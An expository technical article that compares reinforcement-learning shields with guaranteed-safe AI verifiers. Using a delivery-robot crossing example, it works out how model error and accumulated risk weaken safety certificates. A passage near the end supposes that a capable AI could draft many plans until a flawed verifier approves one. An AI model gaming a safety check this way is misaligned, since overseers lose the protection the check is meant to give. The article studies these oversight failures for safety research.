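# What shields built on learned models show about guaranteed-safe AI

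## What do a shield and a guaranteed-safe AI system have in common?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A shield is a second program that blocks any action that is too risky according to a model of the environment. Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals that apply a similar idea to AI systems in general. A system's output is released only after a verifier has proved how likely it is to cause harm, or at least put a bound on that likelihood. Both designs produce a proof about a model, so whether the proof also holds in the real world depends on how good the model is.

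Researchers have built shields for reinforcement learning since 2017, first for computer games and toy worlds and more recently for robotics and driving. They have worked out in some detail what happens to a shield's guarantee when its model is learned from data or is wrong. Guaranteed-safe AI for general-purpose systems is still a research programme, so this work is about the closest thing we have to evidence of how well such a system's guarantees would hold. The strength of that evidence depends on how similar the two designs are.

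### A robot at a crossing

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a kerb and can either wait or cross. If the road is clear, crossing succeeds 999 times in 1,000, and once in 1,000 a car comes out of a side street and hits the robot. If the robot crosses when a car is approaching, the driver brakes in time in 95 cases out of 100 and hits the robot in the other 5. Waiting never causes harm, and after each wait the road is clear with probability 0.7. A successful crossing puts the robot on the opposite kerb with another parcel to carry back. The numbers are made up, but the structure is standard.

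It is a Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of states (kerb with a clear road, kerb with a car coming, collision), a set of actions, and, for every state $s$ and action $a$, a fixed probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of each possible next state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state can depend only on the present state and action. If drivers remember the robot from yesterday and drive differently because of it, these three states are no longer enough to model the road.

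Reinforcement learning searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a lot of reward. Here the robot earns reward for delivering parcels, and nothing in the search rules out collisions, either during learning or afterwards. A shield fills that gap by enforcing a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens. Formally, every violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing later can undo it. An example is "The robot never collides with a car." "The robot eventually delivers its parcel" doesn't qualify, because however long the robot has waited, it could still deliver the parcel later. Safety in this sense doesn't require the robot to deliver anything, so a robot that stands on the kerb forever counts as safe.

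### How the shield works

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapts an existing technique for enforcing rules on reactive systems (programs that respond continuously to inputs) to learning agents. The method needs a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment, which is a coarse, finite description of what the environment can do. The abstraction need not contain probabilities and may include events that never happen, but it must include every event that can.

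An algorithm uses these to set up a game between the environment and the system. In each round, the environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, then the system picks an action, and the rounds continue forever. The algorithm computes the winning region, the set of positions from which the system can always avoid the bad states, whatever the environment does. The shield then permits exactly those actions that are sure to keep the game inside that region.

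Solving the game lets the shield take future steps into account. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. The inflow is at most 2 litres a second. Once the valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds, and the outflow may be zero in that time. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, even if the tank still has room.

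A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the agent choose freely and replace its choice with a safe action only when that choice is unsafe. The second arrangement works even with a finished policy that nobody can retrain, and the agent doesn't need any information about the shield. Either way, the guarantee does not depend on how the agent works inside, which is most of the appeal when the agent is a neural network.

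Shielding worked very well in the experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues. They tested it on a robot in grids of 9 by 9 and 15 by 9 cells, a car driving round a block, the Atari submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. But nobody had to guess how these environments worked, because the abstractions for the grid worlds were exact and the Seaquest shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen straight from the game's simulator.

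At the crossing, an absolute shield of this sort runs into trouble. A collision is possible even on a clear road, so the shield forbids crossing altogether and the robot never delivers anything. The engineer could delete the side street from the abstraction, but then the proof is about a different road. The usual way out is to accept a little risk. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, sets out the standard probabilistic version. Pick a horizon of $h$ steps and a risk limit $\varepsilon$, and compute the smallest achievable probability of reaching a bad state within $k$ steps:

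$$V_k(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $V$ is always 1 in a bad state and $V_0$ is 0 everywhere else. The shield permits an action if the risk of taking it, and of then behaving as safely as possible, is at most $\varepsilon$. From either kerb the smallest achievable risk is zero, since the robot can wait. Crossing on a clear road therefore carries a risk of 0.001, and crossing in front of a car 0.05. With a limit of 1% the shield permits the first and blocks the second, which is roughly what a sensible pedestrian would do.

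Even with a correct model, though, a shield can let the total risk exceed the limit. If the robot makes twenty clear-road crossings in a shift, the chance of at least one collision is $1 - 0.999^{20}$, or about 2%, which is double the limit. The shield permits every crossing because each calculation assumes that the robot will take no further risks. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that the probabilistic shields in common use do not guarantee the overall limit, and prove that no shield can both guarantee it and leave every safe policy unchanged.

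In Heck and colleagues' counterexample, chance sends the agent down one of two branches with equal odds. Each branch offers one fatal action, and the risk limit is 50%. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one branch has a 50% risk and is within the limit, while an agent that would take it in both is certain to die and is not. The shield sees only the branch that came up, so it can't distinguish these agents when both would take the fatal action there. It must therefore either block some safe agents or let some unsafe ones through. Heck and colleagues also build shields that do keep the overall limit, by taking the agent's past choices into account and giving up some of its freedom of action. It is therefore worth asking which guarantee a shield offers, even before asking about the model.

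Shields have also been used outside grid worlds. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) shield software agents that are built on large language models and issue commands to other programs. They reduce the agent's whole transcript to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether it is inside a protected directory, and sort its commands into a finite catalogue. One entry in the catalogue stops the task and hands control to a human. The result is a small MDP, whose probabilities they estimate from ordinary logs. In a file-system sandbox, seven different shielded controllers, six of them built on open-weights models, produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. The certificate stays valid if someone swaps one language model for another.

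That is a real step towards general agents, but it assumes that the environment does not adapt to the agent acting in it. This seems reasonable for a file system and much less reasonable for a street. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related tool, ProbGuard, which learns a Markov chain from recorded runs of an agent and warns when the probability of trouble gets too high.

### What guaranteed-safe AI proposes

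The main statement of the proposals is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They criticize current practice because testing can find failures but cannot show that none are left. They want AI systems in critical roles to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices.

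By their definition, a guaranteed-safe AI system is one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces the guarantee itself, as a proof, a bound on the probability of violation or something comparable. The definition adds three conditions:

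- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation.
- The guarantee is quantitative, and it holds with respect to the world model.
- The world model covers all future effects that matter to the specification, and where feasible it errs on the side of including too much.

The last of these resembles the condition that Alshiekh and colleagues put on their abstraction, except that it applies to everything a general AI system might bring about.

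Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on a scale, which runs from 0 to 5 for world models. The crossing gives a rough idea of what each level would mean.

| Level | World model | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data | A robot trained on recordings of traffic |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the traffic, which nobody can read |
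| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested for whether it gives enough credence to models that humans made | Many learned theories of traffic, compared with those of traffic engineers |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | A model of drivers and side streets that engineers have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law | Braking distances derived from mechanics |
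| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A rule about the robot's software alone, such as never sending a move command before the brake check |

The scale ranks approaches by how much safety they would give if they succeeded, not by how likely they are to succeed. For a busy street, the top of the scale looks far from achievable. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that where a system deals directly with human users, the economy or ecosystems, people may be unable to write an accurate enough model by hand, and a machine will have to learn or generate it.

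The other two scales rate specifications and verifiers. Specifications run from 0 to 7, where 7 encodes everything humans might want in every context. "Do not collide" is a hand-written rule for a limited property, so it rates about a 3. Verifiers run from 0 to 10, and strong guarantees need at least an 8. The dynamic program for the crossing gives a sound bound on the risk within the model, which rates a 9. Small shields are therefore already near the top on verification, and their specifications are modest but clear, so the doubt is about the world model.

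### Matching the parts

| Role | Shield | Guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| The thing that acts | A learned policy | Any AI system, however its makers trained it |
| Description of the environment | An abstraction or an MDP | The world model |
| What is acceptable | A set of bad states, often with a risk limit and a horizon | The safety specification |
| The check | Solving a game or a dynamic program | The verifier |
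| The barrier | Blocking or replacing the unsafe action | Withholding any output that the verifier has not approved |
| The way out when the check fails | A fixed action such as braking | A backup system that brings things to a safe state |

In the formal definition of Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. An MDP is the case where that set always has exactly one member and the system observes the state directly. A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The robot and its shield can be treated together as one policy, with the MDP as the world model and the probability of a collision as the number. If the shield is one of those that keep the overall limit, the shielded robot comes very close to meeting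 the definition as it stands. It may still fail the requirement that the model cover everything relevant, which depends on the road.

So a shield is more a small instance of guaranteed-safe AI than an analogy for it. The larger proposals differ from a shield in how much further they go.

A shield and a guaranteed-safe AI verifier differ in what they judge. In the usual workflow, which *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, engineers do the heavy computation for a shield in advance, but the shield then judges one action at a time, without access to the agent's future choices. A guaranteed-safe AI verifier may examine a whole plan or program before anyone runs it. Given the complete policy "cross only on a clear road, at most five times a shift", a verifier can add up the total risk, about 0.5%, and approve the policy outright. The impossibility result of Heck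 and colleagues does not apply, because the policy specifies what the agent would do in the other branch. However, checking every branch of a large neural network's behaviour is far harder than checking its next move, and the 0.001 risk per crossing in the sum still comes from the model.

The proposals also allow richer specifications than "no collision within 200 steps". Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind probabilistic temporal logic, which can express claims about the order and likelihood of events, and causal counterfactuals. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme in this area, gives the example of a cap on the probability of harm relative to what would have happened had the system done nothing. For the robot, that might mean that it must not make the road more dangerous than if it had stayed in its depot. This is a better specification than "do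 not collide" because it covers accidents between other people. But the model has to do a good deal more, since it must now predict traffic on a road without the robot.

Finally, a guaranteed-safe AI system may use several kinds of model at once. The self-driving car that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch has some model components written by experts and others learned by a machine, and it might represent human behaviour as a set of possible actions without probabilities. Ammann wants a common mathematical language that can express deterministic, random and merely possible behaviour together. Shields differ here only in degree, since the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* can already replace probabilities with an adversary's choices where the user wants worst-case safety.

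The programme that Ammann directs at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through verifying "gatekeepers". It now considers timely international agreement on that less likely, and is moving £18 million into tools for modelling and verification. It cites the speed of AI progress and the state of international consensus as its reasons. It does not cite model error, so the change of plan is no evidence either way on whether the guarantees could work.

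### The argument from shields

If a shield is a small guaranteed-safe AI system, its weaknesses ought to carry over. Put as an argument, the worry has four premises:

1. A shield's guarantee holds only relative to its model.
2. Errors in learned models accumulate over time.
3. A general agent's world is harder to model than the environments in which researchers test shields, above all where people respond to what the agent does.
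4. Guaranteed-safe AI has no remedy for this that shields lack.

The conclusion would be that guaranteed-safe AI cannot deliver guarantees as strong as those it promises, which are numerical bounds that deserve the kind of confidence people place in aircraft certification.

Nobody in this literature seriously disputes that the guarantee is relative to the model. In the correctness proof of Alshiekh and colleagues, any position in the game where the environment has departed from the abstraction counts as a win for the system, so the proof no longer applies there. If cars come out of the side street at the crossing once in 50 times instead of the once in 1,000 that the model assumes, the shield still permits the robot to cross, at twenty times the risk in the certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues include the same limitation in their definition of guaranteed-safe AI.

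How much the errors accumulate can be calculated, and the result depends heavily on the time horizon. A guarantee for the robot's next ten seconds at the crossing is a much weaker claim than one for its working life.

The claim about general agents is empirical, and it is surely truer of some uses than of others. Dalrymple and colleagues list applications as different as stabilising the climate and translating programs from one language to another, where the world model is little more than a description of valid inputs and of what an attacker can do. People make the world harder to model because they learn. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car's test record may stop being valid if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. They raise this as a problem for safety testing, but a world model fitted to drivers' earlier behaviour has the same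 problem.

The remaining claim, about remedies, is the most open to challenge. Several of the safeguards that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest have obvious counterparts in shields: an allowance for uncertainty in the model, worst-case assumptions about people, a short horizon, and a monitor with a fallback. But they also suggest safeguards that go beyond the ordinary shield, such as weighing many world models at once, having experts audit causal models written by an AI system, deriving models from physics, and checking a whole plan before use. Premise 4 holds only if these additional safeguards work no better against a wrong model than the remedies shields already have.

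## How much does a small error in the model weaken the guarantee?

How well the robot's safety guarantee holds in deployment depends on how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones at each step and on how many steps the robot relies on them. The formula combining these two numbers takes only a few lines to derive, and the guarantee it gives weakens quickly as the number of steps grows.

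### From one step to many

Suppose again that a car comes out of the side street on one crossing in 50, but on only one in 1,000 in the model. In the world, a crossing is safe with probability 0.98 and ends in a collision with probability 0.02. In the model, the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001. Adding the smaller probability for each outcome, 0.98 and 0.001, gives the overlap of the two distributions, 0.981. Subtracting the overlap from 1 gives their total variation distance, 0.019, which is the most that their probabilities for any event at that step can differ. The model error, $\eta$, is the largest such distance over all states and actions.

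Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\eta$ of the overlap. Their argument is about the system's state at a given moment. Safety depends on the whole history, since a collision counts whenever it happens, but the same idea works for histories too.

Fix the policy and the starting state, and consider all possible histories of $n$ steps. The probability of a history is a product, with one factor for each choice of action and one for each transition. Only the transition factors differ between world and model. Marking the model with hats, and writing $\pi(a_t)$ for the probability that the policy picks action $a_t$ after what has happened so far, we get

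$$\sum_{\text{histories}} \min\bigl(\Pr, \widehat{\Pr}\bigr) \;\ge\; \sum_{\text{histories}} \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} \pi(a_t)\,\min\bigl(P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),\, \hat P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\bigr) \;\ge\; (1-\eta)^n.$$

The first inequality holds because the smaller of two products is at least the product of the smaller factors. For the second, we sum over the final state first. Whatever the earlier states were, the last transition contributes a factor of at least $1-\eta$. Factoring this out and repeating the argument for each earlier transition gives the lower bound $(1-\eta)^n$ after $n$ steps.

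World and model can disagree about an event only on the probability outside the overlap. So for any event $E$ that depends on the first $n$ steps,

$$\bigl|\Pr(E) - \widehat{\Pr}(E)\bigr| \;\le\; 1-(1-\eta)^n \;\le\; n\eta.$$

If a verifier certifies a policy at risk $p$ over $n$ steps, the true risk is at most $p + n\eta$. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves the same bound for systems with infinitely many states.

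In the crossing example, the modeled risk of twenty clear-road crossings is 2.0%. With $\eta = 0.019$, the bound adds 31.9 percentage points, giving a maximum risk of 33.9%. The true risk is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33.2%, so the bound is nearly exact in this case.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula of the same form in a footnote. They conclude that if a policy provably meets its specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the policy will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This matches the bound for $p = 0$, because we can interpret a model error of $\eta$ to mean that at each step the world does what the model predicts with probability $1-\eta$ and may do anything otherwise. The chance that the "otherwise" case never occurs in $n$ steps is $(1-\eta)^n$.

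The footnote's $\varepsilon$ has to be the chance of a departure at each step, given that there has been none so far. Some doubts about a model apply only once, to the whole run. For example, a 5% chance that the engineers have modelled the wrong junction weakens the guarantee by 5%, however long the robot runs.

### How fast the guarantee runs out

Suppose a verifier certifies a policy at $p = 0.001$ for each of the horizons below, the model error is $\eta = 0.0001$, and the robot makes ten decisions a second. That would be a very good model of a street, since it misplaces at most a ten-thousandth of the probability in any situation.

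| Steps | Time | Limit on true risk, $p + 1-(1-\eta)^n$ | Simpler limit, $p + n\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 seconds | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 0.096 | 0.101 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 0.633 | above 1 |
| 100,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | above 1 | above 1 |

After ten seconds, the limit is already eleven times the certified risk. The guarantee is almost gone after about 15 minutes and completely gone after an afternoon.

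The last column fails at long horizons because, as Lobel and Parr explain, it allows the model to misplace a total probability greater than 1. The sharper formula avoids this but helps little in practice, because the two agree closely when $n\eta$ is small, and nobody would want to rely on a certificate when it isn't.

Longer time steps don't help by themselves either. If the robot's model predicts a second at a time instead of a tenth of a second, there are a tenth as many steps, but each can contain about ten times as much undetected error. The change helps only if the model predicts a whole second more accurately in one step than by chaining ten short predictions.

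A model can also look very realistic and still be too inaccurate to support a safety guarantee. Bian and Abate relate the distance between two systems to a guessing game. An observer sees a record from either the world or the model, chosen by a fair coin, and has to say which it came from. With $\eta = 0.0001$ and 1,000 steps, even a perfect observer is right at most 55% of the time. Yet the true risk can be nearly 10 percentage points higher than the risk in the model. Showing that a simulator's output is hard to tell from the real thing is therefore weak evidence that the risk is below one in a thousand.

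Even with a perfect certificate, where $p$ is zero, keeping the risk to one in a million over 100,000 steps requires $n\eta$ to be at most $10^{-6}$, so $\eta$ must be at most $10^{-11}$. At ten decisions a second, 100,000 steps take less than three hours.

### How much data a small error takes

If the model comes from data, its error depends on how much data there is. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from the true value, gives the number of observations that is enough to learn one probability to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$:

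$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

This comes to about 1.8 million observations for an accuracy of 0.001 at 95% confidence, and 184 million for 0.0001, the error assumed in the table. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) uses the same formula to decide how many futures a shield must simulate to estimate the risk reliably. Simulated futures are much easier to obtain than observations of real crossings, but simulating more of them does not correct the model.

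A model also needs a whole distribution over next states for each state and action, not just one probability. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) calculate how many visits are enough to learn such a distribution to within a given distance. For a grid world with four possible next states and a deterministic policy, their formula gives about 81 million visits to a single state for an accuracy of 0.001.

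A small model error weakens the guarantee more over a longer horizon, because the error accumulates. To keep the accumulated error below $\varepsilon$ over $H$ steps, the error per step must be below $\varepsilon/H$, and the data needed grows with the inverse square of the error allowed per step. The number of visits to every state and action in the theorem in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) therefore grows with $(H/\varepsilon)^2$, so a guarantee that covers ten times as many steps with the same $\varepsilon$ needs a hundred times as much data.

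Hoeffding's inequality, though, gives a looser bound than necessary for rare events such as accidents. If a robot makes $m$ crossings without a collision, one can be 95% confident that the collision rate is below about $3/m$. About 30,000 collision-free crossings are therefore enough to show that the rate is below 0.0001, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires 184 million observations. Showing that the rate is below $10^{-11}$ would still take about 300 billion crossings without a single collision. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each crossing 1,000 times a day, would need 82 years, and the traffic would have to stay the same throughout.

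The shields researchers have built can use much less accurate models, because they look only a short way ahead and accept a lot of risk. In experiments on Atari games, Goodall and Belardinelli set the risk limit at 10% over the next 30 steps. Their shield allows an action only if the simulated risk is at most 1%, which leaves the other nine percentage points as a margin for error. Their theorem then requires a model error of at most $0.09/30$, or 0.003. Whether a neural world model like theirs is that accurate is a separate question. A 10% risk every 30 steps is reasonable for a computer game but far too high for aircraft.

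A guarantee of one in a million is still possible, but over long horizons counting outcomes alone can't make the model accurate enough. That accuracy also requires knowing something about how the system works. For example, braking distances follow from mechanics, and the rules of a programming language are fixed by definition, so they contain no error.

### When the bound is too pessimistic

No better bound can be derived from $\eta$ and $n$ alone. Lobel and Parr prove this with a pair of two-state systems. In one, each state leads only to itself, while in the other, the good state leads to the bad one with probability $\eta$ at every step and there is no way back. Bian and Abate use essentially the same example. In the crossing example, the equivalent is a model that omits a side street from which, in reality, a car comes out with probability $\eta$ each time the robot crosses. Every departure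 from the model is then a collision, and the chance of at least one in $n$ crossings is exactly $1-(1-\eta)^n$.

Most model errors aren't like this. Suppose the model is right about collisions but assumes that the road is clear after a wait with probability 0.7, when the true probability is 0.5. The model error is now 0.2, and over 20 steps the bound allows a risk of more than 98%. But the robot's actual chance of being hit over a fixed number of steps falls slightly, because it spends more time on the kerb and makes fewer crossings. It also makes fewer deliveries.

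Even errors that affect the answer often change it by less than the bound allows. Bian and Abate test their bound on an invented weather model for a holiday resort, in which rain depends on humidity. They replace the continuous humidity scale with 1,000 narrow bands, which introduces an error of 0.001 per day, and calculate the probability of two rainy days in a row within the next three days. The bound on the error in that probability is 0.003. The coarse model gives 0.3654 and the exact answer is 0.3658, so the actual error is about a seventh of the bound.

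A departure may also be harmless because the system can recover from it. If a gust of wind that the model didn't allow for pushes the robot half a metre off course, the robot can steer back. Suppose only a fraction $c$ of departures lead to harm, and after the others the robot returns to a state from which its certificate holds. The extra risk is then roughly $cn\eta$, as long as that number is small. At a crossing with a hidden side street $c$ is 1, and for a slow robot in an empty warehouse it may be close to zero.

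The bound is a worst case, but to use a smaller figure, someone has to know which errors the model contains, or at least which parts of it matter for safety. This is sometimes feasible. Goodall and Belardinelli note that the model may need to be accurate only in the states relevant to safety, and Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learn only the probabilities that bear on the specification. An engineer can list most of these probabilities for a robot on a street, but it is much harder to say what is irrelevant for a general AI system whose specification covers harm of any kind.

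### Why frequent re-checking doesn't stop risk adding up

From the table, the solution seems simple. If a certificate is valid for ten seconds, a system could issue a new one every ten seconds, or at every step, as many shields do.

Re-checking does help, because each new check starts from the robot's actual state, so errors from earlier predictions don't carry over. A forecast for step 1,000 made at step 990 has only ten steps to drift. If the robot has strayed from the predicted path, the shield can respond before any harm is done. In the formula, re-checking lowers $c$. It doesn't help with departures that are themselves collisions, because by the next check the robot has already been hit.

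Small permitted risks add up even when the model is perfect, as with the robot's twenty crossings in a shift. If each period of 30 steps may carry a 1% risk, the total risk over 3,000 steps, or 100 such periods, can reach $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%. In control engineering, *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) similarly warns that methods that limit the risk in each tiny interval of time can still leave a significant long-run risk.

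To cap the lifetime risk, Goodall and Belardinelli give each step its own risk limit in *RECREG* and require that the limits add up to no more than the total allowed. The simplest scheme divides the total equally. For a 1% risk over 1,000 steps, each check may then allow a risk of only 0.00001, and if each check looks 30 steps ahead, the model error must be below about 0.0000003. A single certificate for the whole 1,000 steps would tolerate an error thirty times larger, because each separate check has to allow for errors over 30 steps even though the robot takes only one of those steps before the next check. Goodall and Belardinelli call the equal split too conservative. In practice, they subtract only each step's immediate risk from the total and keep the rest for later steps.

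The problem is worse for a system with no planned end, because the limits for its infinitely many steps can add up to 1% only if they shrink towards zero. Under the series that Goodall and Belardinelli suggest, the limit at the thousandth step is about six in a billion. To meet these limits, a learned model would have to keep getting more accurate for as long as the system ran.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also use a budget. Their shield starts with the total risk allowed and, at each step, divides what is left among the possible next states so that the expected budget at the next step never exceeds the current one. With a correct model, a robot with a budget of 1% could make ten clear-road crossings at 0.1% risk each, and would then have to wait on the kerb permanently. If every useful action carries some risk, a fixed limit for an unlimited lifetime means the useful actions must eventually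 stop.

A budget also counts only the risk estimated from the model. If the true chance of a collision is one in 50 at each crossing, the same ten crossings carry a risk of 18%, while the shield still calculates 1%. To prevent this, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute the budget from ranges of probabilities instead of single estimates.

### Wrong probabilities, missing transitions and missing states

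So far we have treated model error as a single number, but a model can be wrong in different ways, and the bound works better for some than for others.

The easiest error to handle is a wrong probability. For example, the model includes the car from the side street but assigns it a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.02. The bound fully covers this error, and more data will steadily reduce it.

A missing transition is an event that the model treats as impossible, even though the model has states for both the start and the outcome. For instance, it may have a state for "collision" but no way to get there from a clear road. The mathematics still covers this case. If the event really happens with probability 0.0001, it adds 0.0001 to the distance, just as a wrong estimate would. But nothing in the model shows that the transition is missing. A model fitted by counting gives probability zero to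 anything that is not in the data, so simulations run in it will never produce the event. Only the $3/m$ rule, or some other allowance for what the data may have missed, accounts for such events.

Missing transitions matter more under other measures of error. For continuous environments, Goodall and Belardinelli state their condition in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the true and the modelled probability. If the model assigns zero probability to an event that can happen, the ratio and the divergence are both infinite, however rare the event. Their guarantee then no longer applies, although the bound based on total variation would hardly change for a rare event. A missing transition is even more serious in a nondeterministic model, which lists possible events without probabilities, because there is no small error to add to the risk.

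States missing from the model are the hardest case, and the bound as it stands doesn't cover them. It compares two distributions over the same set of states, an assumption Lobel and Parr make explicitly. If the robot's wheel can get stuck in a tram rail and the model has no state for that, the model has no probability to compare with the real one. Engineers can partly repair this by adding a state called "anything else" and counting it as unsafe. A missing state then becomes a missing transition, and the bound applies again, provided that someone can use information from outside the model to limit how often the world ends up in that state.

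A missing state is harder to notice when the model treats two different situations as one. Suppose one shift in ten is foggy, and a clear-road crossing ends in a collision 1% of the time in fog and never otherwise. The average collision rate is then 0.1%, which matches the model, and data pooled from all shifts will confirm it. The certificate is about right over a whole fleet, but on a foggy shift with twenty crossings the risk is 18%, not 2%. In a town where it is always foggy, every shift carries that higher risk. The bound would hold if $\eta$ were the largest error in any weather, here 0.009, but nobody can calculate that without knowing that fog matters.

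Bian and Abate construct an example in which such lumping fails badly. In a row of states, each one behaves almost exactly like its neighbours, but the two ends behave in opposite ways. One system moves to the left end of the row and another to the right end. A comparison that checks only whether each system has entered the row finds no difference between them. One step later, the first system reaches the target state with probability 1 and the second with probability 0. A long enough row produces this failure however small a difference between neighbours the comparison tolerates.

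Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, an AI system is not guaranteed safe if its world model lacks a relevant state. But a proof about the incomplete model would still pass the verifier, which cannot detect what the model leaves out.

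## Can a shield stay sound by allowing for what it has not learned?

Suppose an action fails 2% of the time and a shield's risk limit is 1%. Engineers try the action 50 times. They see no failures with probability $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. If so, a shield that uses the observed frequency as the true probability estimates the risk at zero and permits the action. A single failure would have raised the estimate to 2%, and the shield would have blocked the action.

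Suppose the agent has 100 such actions, each tried 50 times. The estimates will be about right on average, with a mean close to 2%. But around 64 of the actions will show at least one failure, and the shield will block them. The agent must then choose from the 36 or so that happened to show none, and the shield underestimates the risk of every one of these.

The natural fix is to give the shield a range of values for each probability instead of one estimate, and to permit only actions that would be safe even at the worst values in that range. This restores a proper guarantee, but it takes a lot of data, and until the shield has enough, it lets the agent do very little.

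### Searching for good actions finds the model's errors

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) explains that a planner tends to pick actions that the model wrongly rates as good, because it compares many candidates and prefers those with the most favourable predictions. This can happen even in familiar situations, as with the 100 actions above.

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated robot arm. A neural network proposes several short movements, and a verifier uses a physics simulator to predict what each would do over the next five control steps. The researchers added known errors to the verifier's simulator, such as random errors of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects, but did not change the simulator in which the robot acts.

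One selection rule tested by Khattar and colleagues works much like a shield. It discards every movement that the verifier predicts to be unsafe and takes the most promising of the rest. The rule picked a movement that broke a safety constraint in 95 decisions when it had 5 candidates to choose from, and in 161 when it had 75 candidates in the same saved situations. Applying the verifier's predictions more strictly would not have prevented these violations, because the verifier predicted none of them. Khattar and colleagues leave out decisions in which no candidate was predicted to be safe, so part of the rise may come from situations where none of the first five candidates passed the check but one of the other seventy did. That is still a selection effect, because the longer search found an unsafe movement that the verifier wrongly approved.

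More candidates did help on average. Over all 60 test cases, under a rule that trades safety against progress, raising the number of candidates from 1 to 75 cut the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an error-free verifier, the share fell to 4.5%, so the verifier's errors removed about four fifths of the possible improvement.

The same thing could happen in a guaranteed-safe AI system. A capable AI could draft thousands of plans and submit them until the verifier passes one. If the verifier's model has errors, that plan may well have passed because of them.

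### From estimates to ranges

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a standard statistical range, the Clopper–Pearson interval. Suppose an action has gone through $n$ trials without a failure. The upper end of its 95% interval is the failure probability $u$ at which such a clean record would have only a 2.5% chance:

$$(1-u)^n = 0.025, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}.$$

(The other 2.5% is for the lower end, so the interval is a little wider than the $3/m$ rule suggests.) After 50 clean trials, $u$ is 7.1%, and a shield with a limit of 1% blocks the action. Bringing $u$ below 1% takes at least 368 clean trials. An action that really fails 2% of the time has a 0.06% chance of getting that far, compared with 36% under the plain estimate. Hoeffding's inequality would also work but would need 18,445 trials.

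A 95% interval for each action is still not enough when there are many actions. Among 100 actions that each fail slightly more than 1% of the time, two or three would get through 368 trials without a failure, and the agent might then choose one of them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore divide the 5% chance of error among all the transitions in the model, so that with 95% confidence every interval is right at once. Covering 100 transitions raises the requirement from 368 trials without a failure to 826, and covering 250,000 raises it to about 1,600. High confidence takes fairly few extra trials because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of transitions.

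The result is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. "Probably" refers to the 95% confidence that the data were not misleading, and "approximately" refers to the width of the intervals.

### A game against the worst case

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build the intervals into a robust MDP, which has a set of possible transition distributions for each state and action, while an ordinary MDP has just one. Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition of a world model allows such sets, so a robust MDP fits into guaranteed-safe AI without any changes.

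The calculation treats the robust MDP as a game. The agent picks an action, and an imaginary adversary then picks the probabilities from the set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ that are worst for the agent. The smallest risk the agent can achieve against this adversary satisfies

$$\beta(s) = \min_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, \beta(s'),$$

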